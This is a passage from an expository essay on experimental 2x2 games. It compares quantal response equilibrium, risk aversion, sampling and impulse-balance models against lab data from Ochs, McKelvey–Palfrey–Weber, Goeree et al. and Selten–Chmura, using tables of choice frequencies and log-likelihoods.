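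These fits also let λ change from block to block. Goeree and colleagues instead fitted one error parameter to all three of Ochs's games. They estimated μ = 0.66, or a λ of about 1.5, and found that the model then exaggerates the own-payoff effect. If their μ is measured in Ochs's points, the model predicts that row players choose Up 73% of the time when X is 4, but they averaged about 56%.

### Four games at Caltech

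McKelvey and Palfrey tested the model on new data with Roberto Weber. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, used four games with the same structure as Ochs's. The row player earns something only from Up and Left or from Down and Right, and the column player only from the other two outcomes. The payoffs, in cents, were:

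| Game | Row player, Up and Left | Row player, Down and Right | Column player, either winning outcome | Up in equilibrium | Left in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 10% |
| C | 360 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 10% |
| D | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 20% |

Game A is Ochs's X = 9 game with each point worth a dime. Game B multiplies the column player's payoffs by four, and Game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. Comparing these three games, which have the same Nash equilibrium, tests the effect of stakes. Game D lowers only the row player's largest payoff, so comparing it with Game A tests for an own-payoff effect.

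In each of eight sessions, twelve Caltech students played two of the games for 50 rounds each, with randomly changing partners. This gives 300 choices per role for each game in a session. Six sessions included game A, four included B, four included C and two included D.

The table compares the observed frequencies with the best-fitting logit equilibrium for each game. The fits and log-likelihoods for B, C and D are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded session frequencies that Goeree and colleagues list.

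| Game | Observed Up, Left | Fitted Up, Left | Quantal response | Noisy Nash | Nash | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.3%, 24.1% | 69.0%, 11.5% | −2,286.1 | −2,240.8 | −2,388.7 | −2,495 |
| B | 63%, 24.5% | 71%, 22% | −1,479 | −1,500 | −1,604 | −1,664 |
| C | 59%, 25.5% | 63%, 11% | −1,601 | −1,513 | −1,631 | −1,664 |
| D | 55%, 32.5% | 59%, 21% | −815 | −794 | −820 | −832 |

Quantal response fits better than Nash in all four games. It fits worse than noisy Nash in every game except B.

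Noisy Nash fits better overall than quantal response, even though it describes the row players poorly. It predicts 50% Up in every game, but the row players chose Up between 61% and 68% of the time in all six sessions of Game A. Quantal response fits the row players' choices in that game about 66 log-likelihood points better, but it fits the column players' choices about 111 points worse. It predicts that column players choose Left 11.5% of the time, but they chose it 24.1% of the time, a figure that noisy Nash can match exactly. I would not read noisy Nash's better overall fit as evidence that people follow Nash probabilities two-thirds of the time and toss coins otherwise.

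The share of play that noisy Nash assigns to equilibrium is fairly stable, at 65%, 64%, 61% and 58% in Games A to D. The best-fitting λ, measured per dime, varies much more, at 5.4 in A, about 0.75 in B, 2 in C and 7 in D. With Game B's λ, the model would fit Game A worse than coin tosses do. Differences in subjects or payment are unlikely to explain the gap between A and B, since both games used the same laboratory and currency, and subjects in two sessions played both.

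### Raising the stakes

With λ held constant, the logit model predicts that the frequency of Left falls from A to B and again from B to C, while the frequency of Up falls from A to B and then rises in C. Up should still be less frequent in C than in A if λ is above about 0.6 per dime.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found no significant support for any of their four predictions about stakes. The share of Left was 24.1%, 24.5% and 25.5% in games A, B and C, and the share of Up fell from B to C.

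Six of the sessions played two of these three games, so the same people can be compared at different stakes:

| Session | Games | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 68%, 57% | 32%, 20% |
| 2 | A and B | 62%, 65% | 24%, 24% |
| 3 | B and C | 61%, 57% | 36%, 39% |
| 4 | B and C | 69%, 62% | 18%, 16% |
| 5 | A and C | 62%, 59% | 19%, 20% |
| 6 | A and C | 61%, 59% | 22%, 27% |

(Goeree and colleagues print 11% for Left in session 5 of Game A, but the overall average of 24.1% requires about 19%.)

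Only session 1 clearly fits the model's predictions. In both sessions that included Games B and C, row players chose Up less often at the higher stakes. Two sessions per comparison are too few to rule out modest effects, especially because the sessions differ so much. In Game B, the share of Left choices ranged from 18% to 36% across sessions, though chance alone would typically move a session's share by only two or three points.

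The data support the own-payoff effect better. In both sessions that played A and D, subjects chose Up more often in A, by 18 percentage points in one session and 4 in the other, and chose Left less often. Quantal response predicts both differences, while Nash and noisy Nash predict only the difference in Left.

### Why one λ fails in Game A

Under the logit rule, the log odds of choosing the better action equal λ times that action's payoff advantage. Dividing a group's log odds by the advantage therefore gives the λ that would explain its choices.

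Row players in Game A faced opponents who chose Left 24.1% of the time. In dimes, their figures are:

Advantage of Up: 9 × 0.241 − 1 × 0.759 = 1.41

Log odds of Up: ln(0.643/0.357) = 0.588

Implied λ: 0.588/1.41 = 0.42

Column players faced opponents who chose Up 64.3% of the time:

Advantage of Right: 0.643 − 0.357 = 0.286

Log odds of Right: ln(0.759/0.241) = 1.147

Implied λ: 1.147/0.286 = 4.0

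The column players responded to money almost ten times as sharply as the row players, so no single λ can describe both. With λ at 0.4 for everybody, the model predicts 80% Up and 44% Left, and with λ at 4 it predicts 74% Up and 13% Left. The fitted value of 5.4 is only the best compromise between the two groups.

The other three games have the same problem:

| Game | Advantage of Up | Chose Up | Row λ, per dime | Advantage of Right | Chose Right | Column λ, per dime |
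|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.1 cents | 64% | 0.42 | 2.9 cents | 76% | 4.0 |
| B | 14.5 cents | 63% | 0.37 | 10.4 cents | 75.5% | 1.1 |
| C | 62 cents | 59% | 0.06 | 7.4 cents | 74.5% | 1.4 |
| D | 6.3 cents | 55% | 0.32 | 1.0 cent | 67.5% | 7.3 |

In each game, the row players had more to gain from the better action than the column players did, but chose it less often. This difference in choice frequency is smallest in game B, where the two roles' incentives are closest. B is also the only game where quantal response fits better than noisy Nash. In game C, row players chose Down about 41% of the time although it earned 62 cents less on average than the other action, which cost them roughly 25 cents a round.

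Goeree and Holt's single-play experiment has the opposite mismatch. In their high-payoff game, where 96% of row players chose Top and 16% of column players chose Left, the implied λ is about 2.8 per dime for row players and 0.45 for column players. In the low-payoff game, the figures are about 5.1 and 0.41. The column players' λ is nearly the same in both games, but the row players were far more responsive to payoffs in both.

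*The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) likewise reports that a common λ captures the column players' frequencies reasonably well but misses the row players' large shift. Estimating λ separately for each game wouldn't solve this, because no value of λ predicts a share of Top above about 85% in the high-payoff game or below about 35% in the low-payoff game, where only 8% of row players chose it. The single-λ model therefore predicts an own-payoff effect that is too large in repeated play and too small in single play.

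### Letting λ differ between people

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber responded to the poor fit by giving players different values of λ. In their model, each player follows the ordinary logit equilibrium strategy for that player's λ.

Averaging over players with different values of λ can produce pairs of frequencies that no single λ can. Suppose that in Game A a third of the players in each role have a λ of 0, so they choose at random, and the rest have the fitted λ of 5.4. The average shares of Up and Left are then about 63% and 24%, very close to the observed 64.3% and 24.1%.

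Quantal response fit much better once it allowed for individual differences. In Game A its log-likelihood rose from −2,286.1 to −2,012.7, compared with −2,164.9 for noisy Nash. The noisy Nash figure must also come from a version in which people differ, since the single-parameter version can do no better than −2,240.8. Extra parameters inevitably improve the fit somewhat, but even if each of the 72 players in Game A had a separate λ, chance alone would add only about 35 points, and the actual gain was 273. Quantal response also went from fitting worse than noisy Nash to fitting better when both allowed for individual differences, so its advantage does not come merely from recognising that people differ.

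The weakness of this 2000 version is that each player assumes everyone else has the same λ as their own, a belief Rogers and colleagues call "self-centered". Ordinary quantal response equilibrium requires accurate beliefs, and the 2000 version's good fit depends on giving them up.

In Game A, a row player with a λ of 5.4 expects column players to choose Left 11.5% of the time. Up would then be worth only 1.5 cents more than Down, so this player chooses Up 69% of the time. Column players actually chose Left 24.1% of the time, which made Up worth 14.1 cents more. A player with the same λ and accurate beliefs would choose Up more than 99.9% of the time. The model therefore implies that its most careful players underestimate a large advantage round after round, although fifty rounds should give them some chance to notice it.

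Rogers and colleagues describe an alternative in which λ still varies across players but everyone knows its distribution. Players then have correct beliefs about average play, and each responds to the true expected payoffs with their own λ. Rogers and colleagues also consider players who know only about people less responsive than themselves, and they found significant evidence of such beliefs in some of their own games.

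The model would still fail in the Caltech games if players had correct beliefs. At any given λ, a logit player chooses the better action at least as often when its expected payoff advantage is larger. Up's advantage for row players was larger than Right's advantage for column players in all four games. If λ has the same spread in both roles, the share of Up must therefore be at least as high as the share of Right. In Game A, column players chose Right 76% of the time, but row players chose Up only 64% of the time. In the other three games, the share of Up was 12 to 15 percentage points below the share of Right. Differences in λ can therefore explain these data only if players also hold wrong beliefs, or if the row players' large payoffs mattered less to them than the amounts in cents suggest.

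## Does risk aversion account for what noise leaves unexplained?

Risk aversion could explain why the row players in Games A to D responded so weakly to their large payoffs. Goeree and colleagues represent it by assuming that a player values a payoff of x at:

U(x) = x^(1 − r)

If r is 0, the player cares only about the average payoff. If r is 0.5, the player values money by its square root, so 9 is worth three times as much as 1 instead of nine times, which makes a chance of winning 9 much less attractive.

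### Risk aversion without noise

In Ochs's games, payoffs of 0 and 1 have utilities of 0 and 1 whatever r is, so only X changes, to X^(1 − r). With r at 0.42, a row player facing an X of 9 acts like a risk-neutral player facing an X of 3.6.

The row player is now indifferent when the column player chooses Left with probability 1/(1 + X^(1 − r)), which is higher than before. But the column player can win only 0 or 1, so they are still indifferent only when the row player chooses Up half the time.

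| X | Left, r = 0 | Left, r = 0.42 | Left, observed | Up, any r | Up, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 31% | 34% | 50% | 54% |
| 9 | 10% | 22% | 26% | 50% | 60% |

The observed figures come from *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility* (Beggs, 2021). For X = 4, they cover 64 rounds, while the earlier figures of 56% and 35% covered 52. Risk aversion alone explains most of the column players' departure from the usual Nash prediction but none of the row players', so something else must cause the own-payoff effect.

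Noise can make row players lean towards Up, and risk aversion keeps that lean from growing too large. When column players choose Left 26% of the time in the X = 9 game, Up earns 2.3 points on average and Down earns 0.74. With a risk-aversion parameter r of 0.42, the expected utilities are 0.92 and 0.74. A noisy row player still leans towards Up, but Up's advantage is only about a ninth as large in utility as in points.

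### A game with safe and risky actions

Goeree and colleagues designed a new game, which they call Game 4, to separate the two explanations. The payoffs are in cents:

| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Up | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Row chooses Down | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Each player has a safe action, Up or Left, which pays 160 or 200, and a risky one, Down or Right, which pays 10 or 370. The expected payoffs are:

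Up: 160 + 40q

Down: 10 + 360q

Left: 200 − 40p

Right: 370 − 360p

Up is better for the row player when the column player chooses Left less than 46.9% of the time, and Left is better for the column player when the row player chooses Up more than 53.1% of the time. In the risk-neutral Nash equilibrium, row players therefore choose Up 53% of the time and column players choose Left 47% of the time.

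Adding noise can't raise Left above 50%. If Left were above 50%, Down would be the better action for the row player, who would choose it more than half the time, so p would be below 50%. But when p is below 50%, Right is better for the column player, who would then choose Left less than half the time, contradicting the assumption.

The proof covers every quantal response equilibrium with risk-neutral players, not just the logit version. It requires only that players choose the better of two actions more often than the worse one. Goeree and colleagues explain in their 2018 article that this holds whenever the random errors in the two payoffs are independent and come from the same distribution, because each error is then equally likely to be the larger one.

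Sixty-eight students at the University of Virginia, Caltech and Pasadena City College played the game in six sessions of 10 or 12 people. They kept the same role for ten rounds and changed partners at random. Column players chose Left 65% of the time, and row players chose Up 47% of the time. The share of Left ranged from 52% to 72% across sessions. If each session were equally likely to fall above or below one half, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six falling above it. Six sessions is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain why the overall share was 15 percentage points above one half.

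The best a risk-neutral logit model can do with these data is to set λ to 0 and predict coin tosses, for a log-likelihood of about −471. With risk aversion added, Goeree and colleagues report −455.8. (Beggs reports −480.4 for the risk-neutral model, but this can't be its best fit, since coin tosses do better.)

Risk aversion helps because it raises the relative value of the two middle payoffs. A payoff of 160 cents lies 42% of the way from 10 to 370 in money, but 57% of the way in utility when r is 0.44. Column players therefore find Left more attractive than they would if they were risk neutral, which fits the data.

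Risk aversion also makes the safe action, Up, more attractive to row players, but column players choose Left more often, which makes the 370 from Down more likely. Without noise, an r of 0.44 would raise the equilibrium share of Left to 63% and lower the share of Up to 37%. Noise brings Up back towards 50%, and the combined model comes very close to the observed shares of 47% for Up and 65% for Left.

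### Is r the same in different experiments?

A model with two free parameters should be able to match two frequencies, so the close fit in Game 4 proves little. More of the weight rests on whether the same r works elsewhere. Goeree and colleagues estimated r and the error parameter μ separately for three sets of data, with these results (standard errors in parentheses):

| Data | r | μ |
|---|---|---|
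| Ochs's three games | 0.42 (0.06) | 0.010 (0.003) |
| Game 4 | 0.44 (0.07) | 0.150 (0.060) |
| Games A to D | 0.43 (0.02) | 0.042 (0.004) |

The three estimates of r are almost identical. Goeree and colleagues also cite estimates of 0.52 from laboratory auctions and 0.56 from real timber auctions.

Games A to D are the most demanding of the three, because two parameters have to match eight frequencies. Beggs fitted the model again with and without risk aversion, using one set of parameters for Ochs's two asymmetric games and another for Games A to D. Each cell gives the share of Up and then of Left:

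| Game | Observed | Noise only | Noise and risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, X = 4 | 54%, 34% | 62%, 31% | 56%, 33% |
| Ochs, X = 9 | 60%, 26% | 65%, 27% | 59%, 26% |
| A | 64%, 24% | 72%, 12% | 65%, 26% |
| B | 63%, 24% | 56%, 11% | 57%, 24% |
| C | 59%, 26% | 56%, 10% | 58%, 23% |
| D | 55%, 33% | 64%, 23% | 59%, 35% |

With risk aversion, every prediction for Games A to D is within six percentage points of the data, while the noise-only model misses the share of Left by 10 to 16 points. The next table compares the models' combined log-likelihoods for these four games. The observed frequencies are enough to calculate the log-likelihoods for the models that Beggs did not fit.

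| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0 | −6,654 |
| Nash | 0 | −6,450 |
| Noise only | 1 | −6,288 |
| Risk aversion only | 1 | −6,052 |
| Noise and risk aversion | 2 | −5,927 |
| Perfect match to all eight frequencies | 8 | −5,911 |

(The journal version of the paper by Goeree and colleagues, published in 2003, gives −5,898.8 for the combined model. Beggs points out that this is better than a perfect match, so it must be a mistake.)

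Risk aversion without noise fits these games much better than noise without risk aversion. The risk-aversion model always predicts 50% Up, but it gets the share of Left nearly right, where the noise-only model fails. Adding noise to risk aversion improves the fit by another 125 points, mostly because the combined model can predict that row players favour Up.

Allowing for risk aversion also removes most of the difference between the two roles' λ estimates. In Game A, the row players' choices implied a λ of 0.42 per dime and the column players' a λ of 4.0. With r at 0.43, and a dime still counting as one unit, Up's advantage falls from 1.41 units to 0.08, and the row players' implied λ rises to 7. The column players' λ stays at 4 because they can win only one dime or nothing. In each of the four games, the larger λ is now less than three times the smaller, compared with between three and about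 twenty times without risk aversion.

The estimates of μ vary far more than those of r, with the largest fifteen times the smallest. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff scale, subjects and procedure explain the variation. The units also differ, since there is no obvious way to convert Ochs's lottery tickets into cents.

Units can't be the whole explanation, though, because λ also varied among Games A to D, which used the same laboratory and currency. When Beggs let both parameters differ among these games, λ ranged from 1.15 to 3.91, and the differences were statistically significant. Without risk aversion, the range was wider, from 0.75 to 7.33. Even with risk aversion, a λ estimated in one game can't be relied on to predict play in another.

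### The missing effect of stakes

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found no significant effect of raising the stakes. Goeree and colleagues argue that risk aversion explains why, because larger payoffs make a player more responsive but curved utility dampens this effect. With r at 0.43, quadrupling payoffs multiplies their utilities by only 2.2.

They concentrate on the change from Game B to Game C, which multiplies the row player's payoffs by four. According to Beggs's estimates, the risk-averse model predicts that this raises the frequency of Up by less than half a percentage point and lowers the frequency of Left by one point. But the noise-only model predicts equally small changes at its own best-fitting λ, so the comparison does not favour either model.

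The change from A to B, which multiplies the column player's payoffs by four, is more informative. The noise-only model predicts a 16-point fall in the frequency of Up, and the risk-averse model predicts a 7-point fall. The actual fall was about one point. Adding risk aversion therefore cuts the predicted fall by more than half, but the prediction is still about six points too large.

### The same people's choices between lotteries

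So far r has been a number that makes the model fit. Goeree and colleagues also measured it in a task with no opponent. The subjects chose between a safe and a risky lottery ten times:

Safe lottery: 200 cents with probability s, otherwise 160

Risky lottery: 370 cents with probability s, otherwise 10

Subjects made ten choices, with the probability s rising from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and were paid for one choice picked at random. The options in each choice were the row player's options in Game 4, with s replacing the probability that the column player chooses Left. Unlike in the game, subjects knew s and didn't have to guess what another person would do.

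A risk-neutral person would choose the safe lottery four times, up to s = 40%. Subjects chose it 5.4 times on average, and the share of safe choices was between 52% and 56% in every session. About a third of subjects made six safe choices, the most common number. Goeree and colleagues estimate r at 0.31 (standard error 0.03) from these choices.

If we put this r into the model of Game 4 and keep the game's μ of 0.150, the predicted share of Left is about 59%. This is well above the risk-neutral limit of 50%, though short of the observed 65%. This result is the best evidence that risk aversion plays a part in these games, because the r comes from a different task. However, the check compares group averages, and the evidence would be stronger if the individuals who chose more safe lotteries also chose Left more often.

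This amount of risk aversion is not unusual in laboratory experiments. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, used a similar list of lottery choices and found that most people were risk averse with payoffs of several dollars. Goeree and colleagues note that Holt and Laury's average estimate was similar to theirs but rose when the payoffs were 20 to 90 times larger. A constant r is therefore only an approximation, and Goeree and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to losses or large gains.

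Being this cautious about a few dimes is also odd. Someone with $1,000 who judged each gamble by its effect on their total wealth would be almost risk-neutral about winning 90 cents, even with an r of 0.43. The model works only if people judge each payoff separately from everything else they own.

### Is it really risk aversion?

Ochs's data pose a more specific problem for the risk-aversion explanation. He paid subjects in lottery tickets, which in theory makes them risk-neutral, so the risk-aversion parameter r should be zero in his games. The estimate was 0.42, about the same as in the games that paid cash. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets failed to make subjects risk-neutral. But r may instead measure something other than a dislike of risk, such as a tendency to value nine tickets less than nine times as much as one.

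Friedman and Ward found the same tendency in their ticket-paid games, and because they asked subjects for their beliefs, they didn't have to assume the beliefs were accurate. In the X = 80 game, Up has the higher average payoff when Left is more than 20% likely. But row players chose Up more than half the time only when they thought Left was at least about 35% likely. Friedman and Ward rejected linear utility for 37 of the 54 row players, and 31 of those 37 undervalued large payoffs. They advise against calling this risk aversion, since the payoffs were chances of winning a fixed prize.

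Friedman and Ward estimate the curvature for all row players together at 0.87, about twice the figure for Ochs's games. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Friedman and Ward used a different rule for noisy choice. But they also warn that a model can misestimate risk aversion if it attributes all the noise to people's actions when some of it is in their beliefs. The three estimates near 0.43 may agree partly because they all came from the same model.

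Players might instead misjudge probabilities. Goeree and colleagues tried a model in which players care about average payoffs but distort the probability of the opponent's action. It fits Ochs's data nearly as well as risk aversion does, with a log-likelihood of −2,075.1 against −2,071.9.

The distortion it requires is the opposite of the usual one, however. In most experiments on risky choice, people give small probabilities too much weight. Here they would have to give them too little. The row player wins the large prize only when the column player chooses Left, which is the less common action. Overweighting that chance would make Up even more attractive, and the model already exaggerated Up's appeal. (Loss aversion, a stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains, is another candidate.)

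Beggs questions whether noise is needed at all. The earlier result that risk aversion alone can't produce an own-payoff effect assumes that a mixture is worth exactly the average of its two actions. Beggs instead assumes that players dislike only the risk from the opponent's choice, not the risk from their own randomising. In Ochs's game, a row player who chooses Up with probability p expects pX if the column player chooses Left and 1 − p if the column player chooses Right. Mixing works as insurance because it provides something in both cases. As X rises, the player puts more weight on Up if r is below 1, but keeps some on Down.

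This model has one parameter and no errors, and it fits about as well as noise and risk aversion together:

| Data | Beggs's model, one parameter | Noise and risk aversion, two parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ochs, X = 4 and X = 9 | −1,239.3 | −1,238.6 |
| Game 4 | −457.0 | −455.2 |
| Games A to D | −5,918.1 | −5,926.8 |

The model also offers a simpler explanation of why raising the stakes had no effect. Multiplying a player's payoffs by four doesn't change its predictions, which are 61% Up and 25% Left in all three games (A, B and C).

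Neither model does as well in a much larger experiment with twelve other games, which Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published in 2008. Beggs's model fits those games far worse than quantal response with no risk aversion. The combined model fits slightly better than noise alone, but with an r of only 0.16. Half of those games are constant-sum, so a player who uses the equilibrium mix is guaranteed its average payoff, and risk has less influence on choices. But if r described a fixed attitude to risk, it should not fall by more than half when the games change.

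Games played only once are also a problem for the risk-aversion explanation. In Goeree and Holt's high-payoff game, nearly all row players chose Top, which paid only slightly more on average. For a player with an r of 0.43 who correctly expected 16% of opponents to choose Left, Bottom would have been slightly better. Risk aversion therefore makes the result harder to explain, unless row players greatly overestimated how often their opponents would choose Left. They may well have done so, since they had no experience of the game to learn from.

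## Do other models of behaviour fit better than quantal response?

Adding risk aversion improved the fit of quantal response but required a second parameter. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, asked whether quite different models, with one parameter or none, could do better. They designed twelve two-by-two games, six of them constant-sum, and recruited 864 students at the University of Bonn, whom they divided into 108 groups of eight. Twelve groups played each constant-sum game and six played each of the others. Each student played one game for 200 rounds, always in the same role and with a randomly chosen partner from the group. The students saw both players' payoffs, learned their partner's choice after every round, and earned about €24 on average.

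Members of different groups never met, so each group counts as a separate observation. That isn't true of experiments like the Caltech one, where the same people played two games in a row.

These are the payoffs in Game 1, in points worth 1.6 euro cents:

| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Row chooses Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Up earns the row player one point more than Down against Left, but ten points less against Right. The row player is therefore indifferent only if Left is ten times as likely as Right, and by the same reasoning the column player is indifferent only if Down is ten times as likely as Up. In equilibrium, row players choose Up 9.1% of the time and column players choose Left 90.9%. The students chose Up 7.9% of the time, which is close to equilibrium, but Left only 69.0% of the time.

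### Playing by small samples

Quantal response equilibrium adds noise to the players' choices. In the two sampling models, the noise comes from limited experience, because players choose what looks best in a small sample.

In an action-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls n of the opponents' past choices and picks the best reply to them, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If k is the number of Lefts in the row player's sample, then:

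p = sum over k of [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × u(k)

Here u(k) is 1 if Up would have earned more against the sample, 0 if Down would have, and ½ if they tie. A similar equation gives q, and the equilibrium is the pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations. Selten and Chmura set n at 7, partly because a well-known psychology paper put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items.

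In Game 1, Up is the best reply only to a sample of seven Lefts, because a single Right would cost more than six Lefts gain. Left is likewise the best reply only to seven Downs. The equations shrink to:

p = q⁷

q = (1 − p)⁷

The solution is p = 5.7% and q = 66.4%. Column players choose Right about a third of the time because they have recently seen an Up, even though Ups are rare.

Payoff-sampling equilibrium, which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 1998, requires less of the players. They don't need to know the payoff table or see what their opponents do. Each player recalls n rounds of playing one action and n of playing the other, adds up what each sample earned, and chooses the action with the larger total:

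p = Pr(Up total > Down total) + ½ Pr(the totals are equal)

Samples of six fit the data best. In Game 1, six rounds of Up earn 60 if the opponent chose Left every time and at most 50 otherwise, while six rounds of Down earn between 54 and 60. So Up comes out ahead only if all six of its rounds met Left. (If all six Down rounds met Right, the totals tie at 60.) This gives:

p = q⁶ × [1 − ½(1 − q)⁶]

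q = (1 − p)⁶ × [1 − ½p⁶]

The solution is about 7% Up and 64% Left.

### Balancing missed payoffs

In impulse balance equilibrium, a player who would have earned more with the other action feels an impulse towards it after the round, equal to the payoff they missed. In equilibrium, a player's average impulses towards the two actions are equal. The model has no parameter to fit, and its players don't try to maximise anything.

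Losses count twice. Selten and Chmura define a loss as any shortfall below the best payoff that a player can guarantee with a single action. In Game 1, the row player can guarantee 9 by choosing Down. To give losses double weight, they halve the part of every payoff that lies above this level, so the row player's 10 becomes 9.5. The column player can guarantee 8, so 18 becomes 13 and 9 becomes 8.5. With these adjusted payoffs, the possible regrets are:

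Row player who chose Up against Right: 9.5

Row player who chose Down against Left: 0.5

Column player who chose Left against Up: 5

Column player who chose Right against Down: 0.5

Each impulse occurs as often as the combination of choices that causes it, so the balance conditions are:

p(1 − q) × 9.5 = (1 − p)q × 0.5

pq × 5 = (1 − p)(1 − q) × 0.5

The first says that the odds of Up are one-nineteenth of the odds of Left. The second says that the two odds multiplied together equal 0.1. The odds of Left are therefore √1.9, or about 1.38, which gives q = 58.0% and p = 6.8%. (Selten and Chmura print 8.8% for Up, but their own formula gives 6.8%.)

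All three models predict an own-payoff effect. In the sampling models the effect comes in jumps, because a change in payoffs alters predicted behaviour only when it is large enough to change the best choice for some sample.

### The 2008 ranking and its errors

To compare the models, Selten and Chmura calculated the squared distance between the predicted and observed pairs of frequencies for each group, then averaged it over the groups in each game and over the twelve games. For quantal response they used one λ for all the games, because fitting it game by game "does half the job of predicting two numbers".

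The next table gives the typical size of each model's error, calculated as the square root of each average, in percentage points. Groups that played the same game differed, so even a model that predicted every game's average exactly would have an error of 7.7. The last column gives recalculated results for the two models whose published parameters can be improved.

| Model | As published in 2008 | With a better parameter |
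|---|---|---|
| Impulse balance | 9.8 | |
| Payoff sampling, samples of 6 | 10.1 | |
| Action sampling | 10.9 (sample of 7) | 9.8 (sample of 12) |
| Quantal response | 16.6 (λ = 8.84) | 10.4 (λ just above 1) |
| Nash | 17.9 | |

In the published results, quantal response came fourth, barely ahead of Nash equilibrium. All three newer models beat both, and the differences were highly significant. Selten and Chmura suggested that λ was so high, and the predictions so close to Nash, because one value had to fit many different games.

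The value of λ was wrong. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data, corrected several errors, and found that Nash clearly fits worst while the other four models perform about equally well. The published frequencies are enough to check this. The squared distance for quantal response is smallest when λ is just above 1, which reduces the typical miss from 16.6 percentage points to 10.4. In Game 1, the prediction for Left drops from 88% to 64%, which is closer to the 69% observed.

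Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, accepted their critics' corrections but disagreed that the four models were equally good. In their new significance test, payoff sampling fit better than quantal response over all twelve games at the 5% level, and action sampling did so at the 10% level. Impulse balance fit significantly better only in the games that were not constant-sum. Quantal response did not fit significantly better than any of the three, overall or in either type of game.

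Most of the apparent failure of quantal response in 2008 came from a computing error. The remaining gap is about half a percentage point, when a typical prediction misses by ten points. That is a small margin for choosing between theories, though it consistently goes against quantal response. In an earlier version of *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'* (2009), Brunner, Camerer and Goeree called it surprising that four such different models were so close in accuracy. The games may not separate the models well, as Selten and Chmura had already suspected.

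Comparing paired games does separate the models. Selten and Chmura made each of the other six games from a constant-sum game by adding a fixed amount to the row player's payoffs when the column player chose Right, and to the column player's payoffs when the row player chose Up. Neither change affects what a player gains by switching actions, so Nash, quantal response and action sampling predict the same frequencies in both versions. In five of the six pairs, however, row players chose Up more often in the altered version. The increase was largest in the version of Game 4, from 28.6% to 36.6%.

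Impulse balance and payoff sampling each correctly predict the direction of the change in Up for five of the six pairs. For the column players, impulse balance is correct for only two pairs and payoff sampling for only three. Cooperation could also explain the extra Up choices, because in the altered games a row player who chooses Up gives the column player a bonus. In a pilot game that was not constant-sum, subjects often reported that they had tried to cooperate.

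### How much of the success is loss aversion?

Brunner and colleagues also suspected that impulse balance had an unfair advantage, because it was the only one of the five models that counted losses twice. They tested this on the game Goeree and colleagues had used to study risk aversion, in which each player chooses between a safe and a risky action. Impulse balance did much better there than the other four models. When Brunner and colleagues added loss aversion to those four, the three non-Nash models among them overtook impulse balance.

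The arithmetic supports them. The safe actions in that game guarantee 160 cents. If we halve the part of each payoff above 160, impulse balance predicts 50% Up and 64% Left, against the observed 47% and 65%. Without the halving it predicts 50% and 47%, no better than risk-neutral Nash equilibrium on the share of Left. The better fit therefore comes entirely from the double weight on losses.

Loss aversion also improves the fit of quantal response. With losses doubled, there is a value of λ at which the logit equilibrium is 47% Up and 66% Left, which matches the data almost perfectly. Loss aversion and risk aversion have nearly the same effect here. Without noise, doubling the losses moves the Nash equilibrium to 36% Up and 64% Left, almost exactly where the earlier estimate of risk aversion put it.

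Selten and colleagues replied that this result does not hold in their own twelve games. Counting losses twice in those games made Nash and both sampling models fit significantly worse. It made no significant difference to quantal response overall, because the fit improved in the games that were not constant-sum and worsened in the constant-sum games. Loss aversion therefore cannot fully explain the success of impulse balance.

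The Caltech games support the reply. Each player's guaranteed payoff in these games is zero, so nothing counts as a loss, and impulse balance has no special advantage. It predicts 75% Up and 25% Left in Games A, B and C, and 67% Up and 33% Left in Game D. The predictions for Left are within a percentage point of the observed shares, but those for Up are 11 to 16 points too high. Multiplying a player's payoffs by four doesn't change the predictions, which is consistent with the lack of an observed effect of stakes.

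Impulse balance has no adjustable parameters, yet it fits the four Caltech games better than quantal response without risk aversion. Its combined log-likelihood, calculated from the average frequencies, is about −6,095, compared with −6,288 for quantal response with one λ and about −6,181 with a separate λ for each game. Adding risk aversion to quantal response raises its log-likelihood to −5,927, a better fit than impulse balance.

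The two sides also disagreed about whether it is better for a model to have no parameters. Brunner and colleagues thought the lack of parameters made impulse balance less suitable for empirical work. Selten and colleagues answered that a model without parameters makes predictions before the experiment, whereas researchers have to adjust the other models after collecting the data. They pointed out that their critics' estimates of λ ranged from 0 to 3.62 across the data sets.

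Some of that range could come from different payoff units. But the sample sizes in the other two models have no units, and their best-fitting values also varied widely, from 1 to 12 for action sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling. If these sizes measured memory capacity, they should not change so much when the payoffs change.

Other researchers have since tried new models on the Bonn data. *A Reason for Unreason* reports that a theory in which players' beliefs depend on the returns at stake, combined with loss aversion, explains the data better than other equilibrium concepts. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) uses the games to test a new variant of quantal response. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) uses the sampling models to infer a player's unknown payoff from people's choices.

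### Learning round by round

Equilibrium models predict only average frequencies, whereas a learning model predicts a player's next choice from the play so far. An experimenter can therefore check a learning model in every round.

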